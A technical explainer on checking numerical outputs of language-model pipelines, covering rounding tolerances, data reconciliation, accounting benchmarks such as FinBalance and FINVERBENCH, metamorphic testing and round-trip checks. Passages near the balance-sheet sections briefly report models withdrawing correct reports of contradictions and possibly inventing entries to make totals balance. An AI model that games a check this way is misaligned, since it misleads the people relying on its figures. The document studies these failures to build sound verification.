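Rounding causes the same problem on a large scale in company accounts. Many companies file their accounts in XBRL, a format that software can read, and XBRL International's *Calculations 1.1* (2024) sets out how to check sums of rounded figures. A reported 5,000 that is rounded to thousands stands for any value from 4,500 to 5,500. Software adds up the lower ends of the parts' ranges, then the upper ends, to get a range for their sum. According to *Requirements for Calculations 1.1*, the reported total passes if its own range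 overlaps that one.

If a report gives the same figure twice with different rounding, the software can narrow the range of possible true values. A value shown as 5,000 (to the nearest thousand) and as 5,500 (to the nearest hundred) must lie between 5,450 and 5,500.

This method never flags correct figures because of rounding, but its tolerance grows with the number of parts. A sum of 100 figures rounded to thousands can be off by 50,000, enough to hide a missing part of that size. A pipeline can avoid this by keeping full precision and rounding only the figures it displays.

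XBRL International points out that the standard does not cover calculations across periods, so checking that opening cash plus the year's change equals closing cash requires separate code. XBRL US's *Financial Statement Tables Calculation Check of Required Context* (2021), a rule that runs on real filings, covers the balance sheet, the income statement and the cash flow statement. According to XBRL US, sums in many real reports are inconsistent, sometimes because a report contains an incomplete period. A failed check may therefore indicate missing data rather than a wrong amount.

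### Tolerances for uncertain figures

Measurement and estimation errors are larger than rounding errors. Chemical engineers have worked on this problem since the 1960s, because the flow meters in a plant never agree exactly, even though whatever enters a pipe junction must leave it. Their method is called data reconciliation, and *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks* (Tamhane and Mah, 1985) reviews its statistical tests. The most useful test for an AI pipeline combines all the balances into one number.

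Let y be the list of measured figures. The matrix A has one row for each balance and one column for each figure, with 1 for a flow that enters, −1 for a flow that leaves and 0 for a flow that plays no part. The true figures satisfy Ay = 0. The matrix S holds the variances of the measurement errors on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. The test computes the residuals and then a single statistic:

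r = Ay

statistic = r′(ASA′)⁻¹r

The prime denotes a matrix transpose. ASA′ is the covariance of the residuals when the figures contain only ordinary random errors, so the statistic measures the residuals relative to their expected scatter. If the errors are normally distributed with mean zero, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per independent balance. A cutoff at the 95th percentile then gives a false-alarm rate of 5%.

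A junction with an inflow of 100 and outflows of 60 and 37 has a residual of 100 − 60 − 37 = 3. If the errors of the three flows are independent, the variance of the residual is the sum of their variances. If the errors are also normally distributed with mean zero, a single balance fails a test at the 5% level when the squared residual divided by its variance exceeds 3.84.

| Standard deviation of each flow | Variance of the residual | Statistic | Result | Chance of catching an error of 3 in one flow |
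|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 / 3 = 3.0 | Pass | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 9 / 0.75 = 12 | Fail | 93% |

The same residual passes with imprecise meters and fails with precise ones. In the units of the flows, the tolerance is about 3.4 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. The code is short:

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import chi2

A = np.array([[1, -1, -1]])       # inflow minus the two outflows
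y = np.array([100, 60, 37])
S = np.diag([1.0, 1.0, 1.0])      # variance of each flow

r = A @ y                                         # 3
statistic = r @ np.linalg.inv(A @ S @ A.T) @ r    # 3.0
passes = statistic < chi2.ppf(0.95, df=len(A))    # cutoff 3.84
```

The result is reliable only if S is accurate. If the errors of the two outflows had a correlation of 0.5, for example because the same technician calibrated both meters, the variance of the residual would be 4 instead of 3 and the statistic would fall to 2.25. A pipeline can estimate S from past answers whose true values are known. Model errors are often far from normal, since many are exact powers of ten, so it is safer to take the cutoff from the statistics of past correct answers than from the chi-square table.

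Testing several balances together can reveal errors that testing each one separately misses. Tamhane and Mah give an example of a process unit with two streams in and two streams out, each a mixture of the same three chemicals. The total inflow and total outflow differ by only 0.6 standard deviations. The separate balances for the three chemicals also pass, with the worst at 1.26 standard deviations. But the joint statistic for the three balances is 8.455, above the cutoff of 7.815. Errors in two of the streams roughly cancel within each balance, but the residuals they leave are improbable in combination.

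Additional balances also help locate the fault. With only the total balance, all four flows are equally suspect. With three balances, an engineer can drop one measurement at a time and repeat the test. In this example, the statistic falls below its new cutoff only when the engineer drops the second or third stream.

Testing every figure separately locates a fault faster, but according to *Flow Fusion, Exploiting Measurement Redundancy for Smarter Allocation* (2024), it produces many false alarms. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level would flag 64% of correct answers. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, each test would need a level of about 0.26%.

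Plant operators also use the balances to correct their figures, but a pipeline should not. If the three measurements had equal error variances, the method would change 100, 60 and 37 to 99, 61 and 38, which balance. This improves the estimates if the errors are random. Greg Stanley and Associates' *A Guide to Data Reconciliation* explains that the adjusted figures can be worse than the raw ones if one figure is badly wrong or the balance omits a leak. Under fault B, scaling the regional figures down to sum to 1 million cars would give the right national total, but the smallest region would still be counted twice and the other four would be 11% too low.

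### Errors that leave the balance intact

If the figures y contain an additional error d, the residuals Ay become A(y + d) = Ay + Ad. When Ad = 0, the residuals stay the same, so the test cannot detect the error at any tolerance.

The simplest case is two errors that cancel. If someone records 5 units of flow at the wrong outlet, the outflows become 65 and 32 instead of 60 and 37, and the residual is still 3. Accountants have the same problem when someone books a cost to the wrong account. In the electricity example, leaving out one region and counting another twice would pass the car-count test only if the two regions had almost the same number of cars. The closest pair differs by 23,000 cars, so the test would catch this error.

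Scaling errors are the other common kind that balance checks miss. If a set of figures balances exactly, so does the same set multiplied by 100. Checking that the regional electricity figures add up to the national one would therefore not catch faults A and C, which each multiply every figure by a constant.

With n figures and p independent balances, the undetectable errors form a space of n − p dimensions. For example, a junction with three flows and one balance has two dimensions of undetectable error. Each new balance removes one dimension, unless it follows from the others.

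Reversing every sign has a similar effect. *Cyclic changes of frame for designing non-retracing verification cases* (2026) covers simulations that track the surface between two fluids. If the program reverses the orientation of every cell face, inflow becomes outflow everywhere, but the size of the residual stays the same. Comparing the final position with the starting position may not help either, because a fluid that makes a full turn in the wrong direction still ends up in the right place. The paper recommends comparing the sign and size of one flow with a known value, or checking the position partway through. The equivalent for fault A would be comparing one region's electricity use with metered data.

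### Correct entries, wrong balance sheets

The best-known accounting identity is that assets equal liabilities plus equity. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction as a debit to one account and an equal credit to another, so the equation holds after each entry. A balance sheet is the sum of these entries, so it should balance too.

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can produce both journal entries and a balance sheet. Each of its 710 records contains an invented business's opening balances and documents such as invoices, contracts and bank statements. In 480 records the documents are consistent, and the model must write the journal entries and the final balance sheet. The other 230 contain a planted contradiction, such as an invoice whose lines do not add up to its total, and the model must report it and leave the balance sheet empty.

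The researchers scored each balance sheet in two ways. First they compared the sheet that the model reported with the correct one. Then they used code to add the model's own entries to the opening balances and compared the result with the correct sheet. The last column shows how many entries each model wrote as a share of the number expected.

| Model | Reported sheet correct | Sheet from the model's entries correct | Gap in percentage points | Entries written |
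|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | −0.2 | 91% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 4.0 | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 31.3 | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 40.6 | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 26.3 | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 29.0 | 94% |

Four of the six models often wrote entries that led to the right balance sheet but then reported a different one. Adding up the entries in code would have removed these errors. Grok-4.3's small gap is less reassuring, because the model left out most of the entries. Omitting a transaction from both sides of the books leaves them balanced, so the error satisfies Ad = 0.

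Tumpati and colleagues then used the code as a check. It compared the sheet the model reported with the one calculated from the model's entries and returned the difference for each section. For example, the model might have reported current assets of $48,500 while its entries gave $51,300. The message contained no correct answers, and the model had one chance to revise. On a smaller set of 143 records, this raised the share of correct sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3 235B. Prompting Gemini 3 Flash to check its own work changed the share by at most 2.5 points.

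Revising an answer helped more than sampling several new ones. In 45 records, Gemini 3 Flash had written the right entries but the wrong sheet. One revision fixed 84.4% of these records, while using the code to help choose the best of three new answers fixed 28.9%.

However, the models became worse at reporting contradictory documents. Detection fell by 13 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The smaller set has only 23 contradictory records, so these drops are net losses of 3, 4 and 12 records. The drop for Gemini 3 Flash is not statistically significant. A second round of feedback improved Gemini 3 Flash by about 3 more points on the balance sheets, but its drop in detecting contradictions grew to 22 points.

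The check can help the model correct its arithmetic but make it worse at judging whether the documents are consistent. If they are consistent, a difference means that the model added wrongly and should correct the sheet. If they contradict one another, no sheet is right, and the model should stop. The feedback contains only the difference, and Tumpati and colleagues suggest that this pushes the model to reconcile the figures when it should reconsider the documents.

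This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. It applies to records in which the model did not report a contradiction in its first answer, and those would have counted as misses even without feedback. Some of the loss must have another cause, such as models withdrawing a correct report when they revise.

Checking that totals balance also doesn't test whether the cited documents support an amount. Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents in 52% of the entries where it had the right accounts and amount. Stronger citation instructions lowered this rate by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4.

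The documents in *FinBalance* are clean and artificial, and the models it tested are no longer the strongest, but newer models still do poorly at accounting. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) gave models 160 tasks written by accountants, such as reconciling accounts and posting transactions. No model solved more than 2.6% of the tasks on all eight attempts, or more than 21.5% on at least one attempt.

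### Planted errors in real accounts

A model can also act as the checker and judge whether finished accounts are consistent. To measure how well this works, Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, planted errors in the annual reports of 43 large US companies. The method has five steps:

1. Take a set of accounts and confirm that its main balances hold.
2. Choose a type of error, which determines the line to change. One type, for instance, makes net income differ between the income statement and the cash flow statement.
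3. Choose a size of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%.
4. Raise or lower the line by that percentage, choosing the direction at random.
5. Record the line, the old value and the new value.

Each faulty version contains one error, so it is clear what a checker should find. A few versions use other error sizes, up to 25%. Panda made 1,942 faulty versions and kept the 43 originals as clean ones. In 119 of the faulty versions, the changed line did not appear in the accounts as displayed, so neither a model nor a person could have found the error. Panda labelled these as not having enough information and excluded them when scoring the models.

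The table shows the results for 43 clean and 62 faulty sets of accounts. All the models worked from the same checklist.

| Checker | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Code with 15 rules | 51.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% |
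| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% |

Nine of the fourteen model runs flagged 95 to 100% of the clean accounts, so their high detection rates are almost worthless. The arithmetic was usually right. Of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, 39 pointed to a real difference with a harmless explanation. In Cisco's accounts, for example, cash, receivables and inventory add up to $18.2 billion, while total current assets are $35.0 billion. The remaining $16.8 billion is in assets that the shortened accounts do not list. GPT-4.1 cleared only two companies, whose visible lines happened to add up approximately.

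The checklist probably caused part of the problem, because one of its questions was whether cash, receivables and inventory equal total current assets. Panda wrote a version that warns about omitted lines but did not test it across the models, so the false-alarm rates may not hold for a better checklist. Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms, but the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged every clean set, so a pipeline that relies on a model for this check needs retesting after every model change.

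Rounding also affected the results. A planted error of 0.5% turns $532 million into $534.66 million, and the decimals stand out in accounts that otherwise show whole millions. When Panda rounded the planted values like the rest of the accounts, Claude Sonnet 4's detection rate fell from 100% to 79%, still with no false alarms, and Qwen 3 235B's fell from 93.5% to 83.9%. Anyone who plants errors to test a check should format them like the genuine figures.

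The rule-based verifier uses code to test 15 relationships in the same accounts. With a tolerance of 0.01%, it detected 52.8% of the errors in the full set of faulty versions, including those with hidden lines. It caught all 738 errors in the links between statements, but only 31% of the errors in sums within a statement and 14% of the inconsistencies between years. The size of an error hardly matters at this tolerance, because the code finds any error that breaks one of its rules and misses all others. The detection rate fell to 38.6% at a tolerance of 1% and to 21.5% at 5%.

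Panda also tried 30 rules, including some that are true only if the accounts list every item. The detection and false-alarm rates both rose to 100%. The code made the same mistake as most of the models, which suggests that the incomplete rules matter more than whether a model or a program applies them.

The 0% false-alarm rate with 15 rules is partly a result of how Panda prepared its data. Panda discarded companies whose data broke the basic balances and filled some gaps with values calculated from the other lines, so the clean accounts were bound to pass. Unfiltered accounts would produce some false alarms.

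### When code should do the balancing

Code should do the balancing whenever the pipeline can list every term and supply each one as a number. In *FinBalance*, it would have worked best for the models to write the entries and for code to produce the sheet. This would have raised DeepSeek Chat's share of correct sheets from 6.7% to 47.3% without any revision, and lowered GPT-5's by only 0.2 points.

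If some terms are hidden, code can often replace the equation with an inequality. Cisco's visible current assets cannot exceed its total current assets, because none of the hidden items is negative. The figures, $18.2 billion visible and $35.0 billion in total, pass this test. The test misses errors that leave the visible items at or below the total, but it does not flag correct accounts.

Someone still has to decide whether the list of terms is complete and whether the source documents agree. A model can help, but the pipeline should run this check in a separate call before any balancing starts, and later revisions should not be able to overwrite the verdict. Tumpati and colleagues did not test this arrangement, but it would prevent a revision from removing a correct report of a contradiction. If a balance fails because the addition is wrong, code can redo it. If the cause is unknown, a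 person or a separate process should look for it before the difference is sent back to the model, which could otherwise invent an entry to make the totals balance.

Balance checks catch a smaller share of the errors that the strongest models make. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) examines agents that build financial spreadsheets. Among the weaker agents, 47% of the faulty attempts resulted from errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet, such as modelling 45 loan payments instead of 46. Among the Claude and GPT agents, the figure was 13%, and 85% resulted from misreading the task or from poor professional judgment. In one task, the correct answer was the cash that had flowed in or out of a company's share capital, 26.4 million, but seven agents reported the share capital balance, 933.6 million. A balance check can miss this error because both numbers can come from accounts that balance.

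## Changing the input: limiting cases and other relations that must hold

Checks on bounds and balances use the figures from a single run. Another kind of check runs the pipeline again on an altered question whose right answer is known, or whose answer must relate to the original answer in a known way. This works even when nobody knows the right answer to the original question.

### Questions with known answers

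A known-answer case is a question simple enough to solve by hand. For example, an electric car that uses 18 kWh per 100 km must use 18 kWh to drive 100 km. Under fault A, the pipeline reads the consumption as 18 kWh per km and answers 1,800 kWh, so the test catches the fault. The test misses fault B because the question covers only one region, so nothing can be counted twice. It catches fault C only if the pipeline ignores the stated distance and uses 15,000 km. If the wrong distance comes from a lookup, the distance in the test question replaces it and the test misses the error.

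A limiting case pushes an input to an extreme, usually zero or infinity, where the answer becomes simple. Take the monthly payment on a loan P at a monthly interest rate r over n months:

payment = Pr / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

As the monthly interest rate r approaches zero, the monthly payment on a loan of P over n months approaches P/n. As n approaches infinity, the payment approaches Pr, the interest alone. The table shows both limits for a loan of 46,000, with a term of 46 months for the first and a rate of 1% a month for the second.

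| Error in the program | Payment at zero interest | Payment on an endless loan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 460 |
| One payment too few | 1,022 | 460 |
| Yearly rate of 12% used as the monthly rate | 1,000 | 5,520 |

Each limit catches an error that the other misses, so both are worth testing. The zero-rate test should use a tiny rate, because at zero the formula divides zero by zero.

Checking the limit at zero often reveals few faults. A country with no electric cars uses no electricity for them, and the pipeline gives this correct answer with each of the three faults. Known-answer cases in general cover very few inputs, as Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014) point out in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* A program that correctly gives 1 for the sine of 90° may still be wrong at 57.3°.

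### Relations between two answers

Most altered questions have no known answer either, but their answers must still relate to the original answer in a known way. For example, the sine of x equals the sine of 180° − x. If a program gives 0.8415 for 57.3° and 0.8402 for 122.7°, at least one value is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the correct sine of either angle.

Software testers call this metamorphic testing. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026), T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed it in 1998 for programs without an oracle, a reliable way to decide whether an output is correct. A metamorphic relation pairs a change to the input with the change that must follow in the output. Once someone has written down a relation, software can apply it to any number of questions without having the correct answers.

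The table applies five relations to the electricity example, with totals in TWh before and after each change.

| Change to the question | Total should | Fault A | Fault B | Fault C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge the five regions into one | Stay the same | 216 → 216 | 2.42 → 2.16 (fails) | 2.70 → 2.70 |
| Split the smallest region in half | Stay the same | 216 → 216 | 2.42 → 2.29 (fails) | 2.70 → 2.70 |
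| Double the cars in every region | Double | 216 → 432 | 2.42 → 4.84 | 2.70 → 5.40 |
| Set all the cars to zero | Fall to zero | 216 → 0 | 2.42 → 0 | 2.70 → 0 |
| Give the consumption as 0.18 kWh per km | Stay the same | 216 → 2.16 (fails) | 2.42 → 2.42 | 2.70 → 2.70 |

Merging the regions into one exposes fault B because there is nothing left to assemble. If the assembling step doubled an entry even when it was the only one, the merged total would be 4.32 TWh, which also breaks the relation. Splitting finds the fault only if the test splits the right region. If it splits the largest region, the smallest one still contributes an extra 0.26 TWh, so the total stays at 2.42 TWh and the test misses the fault.

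Checking a relation catches only errors that break it. Doubling the number of cars misses faults A and C because both multiply the correct total by a constant, so the wrong total still doubles. Restating the consumption catches fault A because the new wording removes the "per 100 km" that the regional calls misread. No relation in the table catches fault C. Doubling the stated distance would catch it if the pipeline ignored that distance, because the total would stay at 2.70. If the pipeline instead looks up a wrong distance, the error is factual, and changing the question in these ways cannot reveal it.

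Liu and colleagues cite earlier work on choosing relations, which found that good ones make the program behave very differently on the second input. Merging the regions does this by skipping the assembling step, whereas doubling the cars repeats every step with larger numbers.

A broken relation also does not identify which answer is wrong. To locate fault B, a test can set the cars to zero in one region at a time. Removing the smallest region's cars should lower the total by 0.26 TWh but lowers it by 0.52 TWh. Removing the cars in any of the other four regions lowers the total by the expected amount.

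The relation can also be wrong. Doubling the cars doubles the electricity only if each car still drives as far as before. If the pipeline estimates the distance from the number of cars per household, the total may rise by less and still be correct. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a review of 93 studies, describes a trade-off in which relations that are too weak miss failures and relations that are too strong raise false alarms. It adds that relations proposed by language models often sound plausible but are invalid.

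In ordinary software, a few relations can detect almost as many faults as checking outputs against a correct program. Liu and colleagues asked students with no experience of the method to write relations for five small Java programs, and the students produced 16 to 27 per program. The researchers then planted faults in the programs and compared random testing that used a correct program as the oracle with random testing that had no oracle. On average, three to six relations closed at least 90% of the gap between the two. Relations of different kinds did better than similar ones. These programs were deterministic and had exact specifications, so a pipeline of language models will probably need more relations to do as well.

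Researchers have begun to write relations for whole AI workflows. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) requires that changing a document's file format should not substantially change the output. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares the final state of the system instead of the wording of the replies, so two differently phrased requests to book a meeting should leave the same meeting in the calendar. Terragni suggests that, under well-defined constraints, changing the order in which a system calls its agents should not alter the final answer. That test would find fault B if the assembling step always doubled the last region on the list, but would miss it if the step always doubled the smallest region.

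### A relation that gives a guarantee

A few problems have a relation that catches every possible error with a known probability. The classic case is Freivalds' algorithm of 1977, which checks whether a matrix C is the product of two n × n matrices A and B. Each round has three steps:

1. Choose a vector r whose entries are 0 or 1 at random.
2. Compute Br, multiply the result by A, and separately compute Cr.
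3. Reject C if A(Br) and Cr differ.

If C is correct, A(Br) and Cr always agree. If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has some nonzero entry Dᵢⱼ. Entry i of Dr is Dᵢⱼrⱼ plus a sum that does not depend on rⱼ, so at most one of the two possible values of rⱼ makes it zero. A round therefore misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2, and k independent rounds all miss it with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ.

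```python
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng()

def freivalds(A, B, C, rounds=20):          # integer matrices
    for _ in range(rounds):
        r = rng.integers(0, 2, size=C.shape[1])
        if not np.array_equal(A @ (B @ r), C @ r):
            return False                    # C is certainly wrong
    return True                             # a wrong C passes at most once in a million
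```

The standard method of multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications. One round of the check takes about 3 million, and twenty rounds take about 60 million.

The guarantee depends on the random choice. The Huang–Abraham scheme uses no randomness and compares fixed row and column sums. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) points out that infinitely many error patterns satisfy all of its constraints, even for 2 × 2 matrices. Repeating a fixed check does not help, because an error that passes once passes every time, as fault A does when the check is doubling the cars.

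Small changes to the problem can remove the advantage of checking over recomputing. Checking the product of a matrix and a single vector takes about as much work as computing it, according to *Maverick* (2026), a paper on verifying language-model calculations run on other computers. Shortest-path problems use a matrix product that replaces multiplication with addition and addition with taking the minimum. This product seems to be much harder to check, according to *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016). The proof above does not apply to it, because the proof subtracts one matrix from another and taking a minimum has no inverse.

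Most questions that people give to a pipeline have no such relation. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, state that a check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing an error, however the model answers. Their example is a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. A bad schedule may violate only one requirement, so checking one at random exposes it with a probability of at least 1/100. If a person carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, the schedule must pass more than 300 checks before the chance of accepting a bad one falls to 5%, whereas Freivalds' algorithm needs five rounds.

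The schedule is still an easy case, because code could check all 100 requirements, and any schedule that meets them all is correct. The electricity question has no complete list of conditions, and a total based on the wrong distance can satisfy every relation that follows from the formula.

### Many partial checks: an example from physics

Without a guarantee, the next best option is to check several relations that every correct answer must satisfy. *DualityCert* (Yu, 2026) does this for Seiberg duality, a proposed relationship in quantum field theory in which two theories with different particles and forces can describe the same physics at low energies. Experiments usually cannot test such a claim, and the original evidence for it consisted of consistency checks. Yu's program runs four families of these checks with exact symbolic calculations.

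| Family | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Anomalies | Certain sums over the particles' charges cancel within each theory, and others agree between the two |
| Superpotential | Every term in the formula for the interactions has a total charge of exactly 2 |
| Central charge | A number calculated from the charges agrees between the two theories |
| Chiral ring | Counts of certain combinations of fields agree, up to a chosen length |

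A claim that passes receives a certificate, which means only that the program found no inconsistency. The four families of checks also overlap, so they provide less evidence than four independent checks would. For example, the central charge is 3/32 × (3 Tr R³ − Tr R), where the traces are sums over the particles' charges. The anomaly check already compares both traces, so any claim that passes it must also pass the central-charge check.

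Yu then tested whether language models can use the program to repair faulty claims. Yu took pairs that had passed and made 145 faulty claims by deleting a term, flipping a sign, changing a charge or changing the size of one of the symmetry groups. The models had to edit the second theory until the pair passed again. The table shows the share of claims repaired, averaged over three repetitions.

| Model | One attempt | Up to 5 rounds, told only that the claim failed | Up to 5 rounds, told which checks failed | Up to 11 independent attempts |
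|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 8% | 17% | 15% | 42% |
| Qwen Plus | 7% | 14% | 23% | 17% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 12% | 23% | 26% | 54% |

All three models gained from retrying. Only Qwen Plus clearly gained from learning which checks had failed, by 8.7 percentage points; the differences for the other two models were not statistically significant. Yu also compared the independent attempts with a mixed strategy that had the same budget of eleven and tried the three other methods in turn. The mixed strategy did 14.7 points better for Qwen Plus, but 10.3 points worse for DeepSeek Chat and 9.0 points worse for MiniMax-M2.5.

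The rules of the experiment may explain part of the advantage of independent attempts. An unusable reply ended a series of rounds with feedback, but independent attempts continued after one. About a third or more of the series with feedback ended this way. The results are still a reason to test feedback on the model in question before building a pipeline around it.

For 111 of the 145 claims, the final acceptance check was stricter than the checks whose results the models saw. The program compared field combinations up to length 3 during the repair and up to length 5 at the end, so a model could not keep adjusting its answer until it happened to pass the final check. For the other 34 claims, the two checks were the same, and Yu relied on other protections. The feedback never included the numbers behind a failure, and the program rejected any repair that copied the first theory, because two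 identical theories pass every comparison.

A pipeline that stores its first answer and returns it for the altered question passes every relation that requires the answer to stay the same. The second run should therefore have no access to the first answer, and the final check should include at least one relation that was not used during the pipeline's retries.

### Relations for language tasks

Relations between texts are less exact than relations between numbers. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) tests how well they work. The researchers collected 191 relations from earlier papers and built 36 of them into a program called LLMorph. One relation requires the answer to stay the same when the input is paraphrased. They ran about 560,000 tests on tasks such as answering questions about a passage and rating the sentiment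 of a sentence. The three models tested are old (a GPT-4 version from 2023, Llama 3.1 70B and Nous Hermes 2), so the results may not apply to current ones.

On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of the tests, with rates from 0% to 80% for individual relations. The researchers examined more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% of these violations to be real faults and 38% to be false positives.

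Cho and colleagues also compared the results with the known correct answers to the original questions.

| | Relation held | Relation broke |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer correct | 53% | 11% |
| Original answer wrong | 27% | 10% |

As a check on the original answer, a typical relation would have flagged only about 27% of wrong answers (10 out of 37) and about 17% of correct ones (11 out of 64). The relations did better as a test of the model, because many violations with a correct original answer came from a real error in the answer to the altered question. The misses have the same cause as fault C in the electricity example, since a model that gets the original question wrong often gets the altered one wrong in a similar way.

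The false positives had two main causes. Some changes to the input altered its meaning, as when a deliberate misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul". In other cases, the software treated two acceptable answers as different, such as describing Charles II as the son or the successor of Charles I. A pipeline that returns a number avoids most of these problems if code alters the input and compares the totals. Its relations can still fail by chance, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time.

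### Reruns and random variation

Cho and colleagues reran the 99,099 failed tests nine more times each. Only 28% failed in all ten runs, and 62% failed in at least six. They conclude that inconsistency is not a major concern, which is reasonable for measuring a model's overall failure rate. The result is less reassuring for a pipeline that has to accept or reject one answer, because more than a third of these tests failed in five or fewer of the ten runs. Cho and colleagues also did not rerun the tests that had passed, some of which would presumably have failed on another try.

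The solution is to run both versions of the question several times and compare the averages. Suppose the total varies randomly from run to run with a standard deviation of 5%, and the tolerance for the difference between the averages is set to give a false-alarm rate of 5%. The chance that merging the regions reveals fault B is then as follows.

| Runs of each version | Tolerance | Chance of finding fault B |
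|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 36% |
| 2 | 10% | 62% |
| 4 | 7% | 90% |
| 8 | 5% | 99.5% |

A single run of each version would be enough if there were no random variation, but with it, a 90% chance takes eight runs in total. Averaging removes only random errors, so faults A and C still pass the merging test after any number of runs.

These checks can be run with fewer model calls. The original electricity question takes seven calls, but the merged version needs only one if it reuses the distance and consumption from the original run. The lookups then no longer add to the variation. *AgentAssay* (2026) tests AI agents using sequential analysis, a statistical method that allows testing to stop as soon as the evidence is clear. Zheng and colleagues advise recording the model version, prompt and settings with each result, because a provider can change a model between two runs.

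The tests can run occasionally rather than with every answer. Terragni recommends starting with five to ten relations and testing them whenever the model, the prompt or the way people use the system changes. This schedule works for faults that occur every time, such as code that always counts the last region twice. A model that counts a region twice in one run out of fifty would probably pass, and finding that error would require a second run for every answer. Comparing the number of cars with the national registry finds the error without a second run.

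## Round trips: working back from the answer to the question

A round trip starts from the answer and works back to something in the question. For example, dividing the electricity total by the number of cars and the distance should give the consumption stated in the question, 18 kWh per 100 km. Testing a relation between two answers, by contrast, means running the pipeline twice.

Round trips take three forms, which differ in what the software compares and how it judges equality.

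| Form | What to compare | How to judge equality |
|---|---|---|
| Put the solution back into the problem | The two sides of each equation | Code, with a tolerance for rounding |
| Infer a given quantity from the answer | The inferred value and the value in the question | Code, with a tolerance for rounding |
| Transform a document and undo the change | The restored document and the original | Exact match if every character matters, otherwise tests or a comparison of the contents |

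### Putting a solution back into the problem

Checking a solution is often easier than finding it. The formula for the monthly payment on a loan is easy to get wrong, but a short loop can test the result by adding the interest and subtracting the payment each month. The balance should be zero after the last payment. For a loan of 46,000 over 46 months at 1% a month, the correct payment is 1,252.48.

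```python
def final_balance(loan, rate, months, payment):
    for _ in range(months):
        loan = loan * (1 + rate) - payment
    return loan

final_balance(46_000, 0.01, 46, 1252.48)    # about -0.20: passes
final_balance(46_000, 0.01, 46, 1274.43)    # about -1274: fails
```

The first balance is not exactly zero because 1,252.48 is a rounded figure. Rounding changes each payment by up to half a cent, which grows with interest to 0.29 over the 46 months, so the tolerance is 0.29. The second payment amount comes from a formula that counts 45 months instead of 46, so its balance differs from zero by one whole payment.

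A small mismatch does not always mean a small error. Putting x = 2.1 into (x − 2)⁴ = 0 leaves a difference of only 0.0001 between the two sides, although the solution is 5% too high. Substitution also cannot reveal missing solutions. Substituting x = 2 into x² = 4 confirms that solution but does not show that x = −2 is missing.

The check also doesn't test whether the equation fits the question. Suppose a program uses a yearly rate of 12% as the monthly rate, so the payment is 5,550.22. The check fails if the loop uses the correct rate, because the final balance is then about −249,000. But if the loop takes its rate from the same wrong variable, the balance ends near zero and the check passes.

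### Recovering a figure from the question

The self-consistency check in Engelhardt's list for physics students is a round trip of the second form. Under fault A, it gives:

216 TWh ÷ (1,000,000 cars × 12,000 km) = 18 kWh per km = 1,800 kWh per 100 km

The question gives 18 kWh per 100 km, so the check fails. The table shows the result for each fault, first with the figures from the question and then with a return step that repeats the pipeline's mistake.

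| Answer | Total | Implied kWh per 100 km | Implied kWh per 100 km if the return step repeats the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.16 TWh | 18.0 | |
| Fault A | 216 TWh | 1,800 | 18.0 |
| Fault B | 2.42 TWh | 20.2 | 18.0 |
| Fault C | 2.70 TWh | 22.5 | 18.0 |

The tolerance can be tight because the return step uses no estimates. Rounding can change each of the five regional figures by up to 0.005 TWh, so the total can be off by up to 0.025 TWh and the implied consumption by up to about 0.2 kWh per 100 km. Fault B changes the implied consumption by about ten times as much. A round trip therefore finds all three faults, including the two that are too small for a bound to catch.

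The round trip finds fault C only if the question states the distance. If the pipeline looked up the distance and found 15,000 km, the return step has no better figure to divide by. The return step also uses the same formula in reverse, so it cannot detect anything the formula leaves out, such as charging losses.

### When both directions share a mistake

Under fault A, a return step that also confuses "per km" with "per 100 km" computes 18 correctly but attaches the wrong unit, so it finds a perfect match. The return step also passes the answer under fault B if it counts the cars in all six entries, and under fault C if it divides by 15,000 km.

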